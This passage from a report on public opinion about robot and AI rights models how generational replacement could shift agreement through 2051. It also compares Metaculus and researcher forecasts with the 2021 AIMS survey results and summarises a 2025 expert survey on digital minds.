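- each year 1.5 percent of adults die and the same number of young people turn 18
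- 27 percent of new adults agree, like the under-30s in 2021
- 10 percent of the people who die agree.

The last figure is a guess, but it fits the survey, where agreement averaged about 14 percent among people aged 30 and over and was higher among those in their thirties. Under these assumptions, agreement rises by 0.015 × (27 − 10) = 0.26 percentage points a year.

The table compares this with two alternatives. In the first, people become less open as they age, so each age group's views stay the same over time. In the second, people keep their views, and new adults are 10 points more favorable than people under 30 were in 2021.

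| Year | People keep their views | Openness fades with age | New adults are more favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2031 | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| 2041 | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| 2051 | 25% | 17% | 29% |

Even in the most favorable case, fewer than a third of adults would agree after thirty years. In the first case, agreement could never exceed 27 percent. Younger people replacing older ones therefore cannot create a majority unless new generations are far more open to robot rights than young people were in 2021.

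The change would also be hard to detect. Two British surveys of 5,000 people would have to be about six years apart for the difference to exceed its margin of error. If American opinion on legal rights moved at the same speed, surveys the size of AIMS would have to be about 17 years apart. We would therefore expect a nearly flat result between 2021 and 2023 whether or not generations are slowly changing opinion.

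Events can move opinion much faster than generational change does. Support for a ban on sentient AI grew by almost 3 points a year between 2021 and 2024, about ten times the pace of the first scenario. If many people became convinced that a robot was suffering, or if a robot killed someone, the effect could easily outweigh decades of generational change. The calculation shows only how much change to expect from age alone, so it is a poor forecast of what Britons will think in 2051.

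### How well forecasters guessed public opinion

Predictions of public opinion on this subject have been poor. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) describes a test on the forecasting website Metaculus. In March 2022, before the survey results were published, between 30 and 47 forecasters per question guessed how Americans had answered a few months earlier.

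| AIMS statement or question | Median forecast | Result, people with an opinion | Result, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 15% | 37% | 32% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 24% | 58% | 48% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world | 4% | 30% | 27% |
| AI may harm future generations | 66% | 69% | 63% |
| Sentient AI could be possible | 39% | 35% | 35% |

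Metaculus asked what percentage of "U.S. adults" had agreed, which most forecasters would have understood as a share of everyone, so the last column is a fairer comparison. Even so, support for legal rights and for a ban was about twice as high as the median forecast, and the forecast for AI welfare was far too low. The forecasters did much better on harm to future generations and on whether sentient AI is possible. They may have found those easier because people had been discussing dangerous and conscious machines for decades, whereas few had heard of a campaign for AI welfare.

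The Sentience Institute's researchers made similar errors, although they had designed the survey. At 80 percent confidence, about 62 of their 77 predicted ranges should have contained the actual result, but Pauketat reports that only 53 did. Of the 24 ranges that missed, 18 were too low.

Some of these misses may reflect how people answer surveys more than what they believe. In 2021, 27 percent of respondents agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs was among the most important social issues in the world, but only 18 percent thought that any existing AI was sentient. So at least 9 percent agreed without thinking that any existing AI was sentient. A few may have been thinking of future AIs, or wanted to be careful in case existing ones were sentient. Others probably misread "welfare", which the questionnaire didn't define, or agreed out of habit. Forecasters who expected few Americans to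 worry about the welfare of robots may therefore have judged public opinion correctly, even though they predicted the survey result wrongly.

A later survey of 67 experts, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), collected longer-range forecasts. The median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind appears, 60 percent of citizens will believe such minds exist. About 50 of the experts also estimated what share of citizens would favor rights for digital minds. The median was 50 percent for basic protection from harm and 30 percent for civil rights beyond that.

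The experts thus expect people to prefer protection to broader rights, as Lima and colleagues' participants did when they accepted only protection from cruelty. But the experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates for basic protection spanned about 34 percentage points. They gave a median 37.5 percent chance that rights for digital minds would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics, with the middle half of estimates spanning 59 points.
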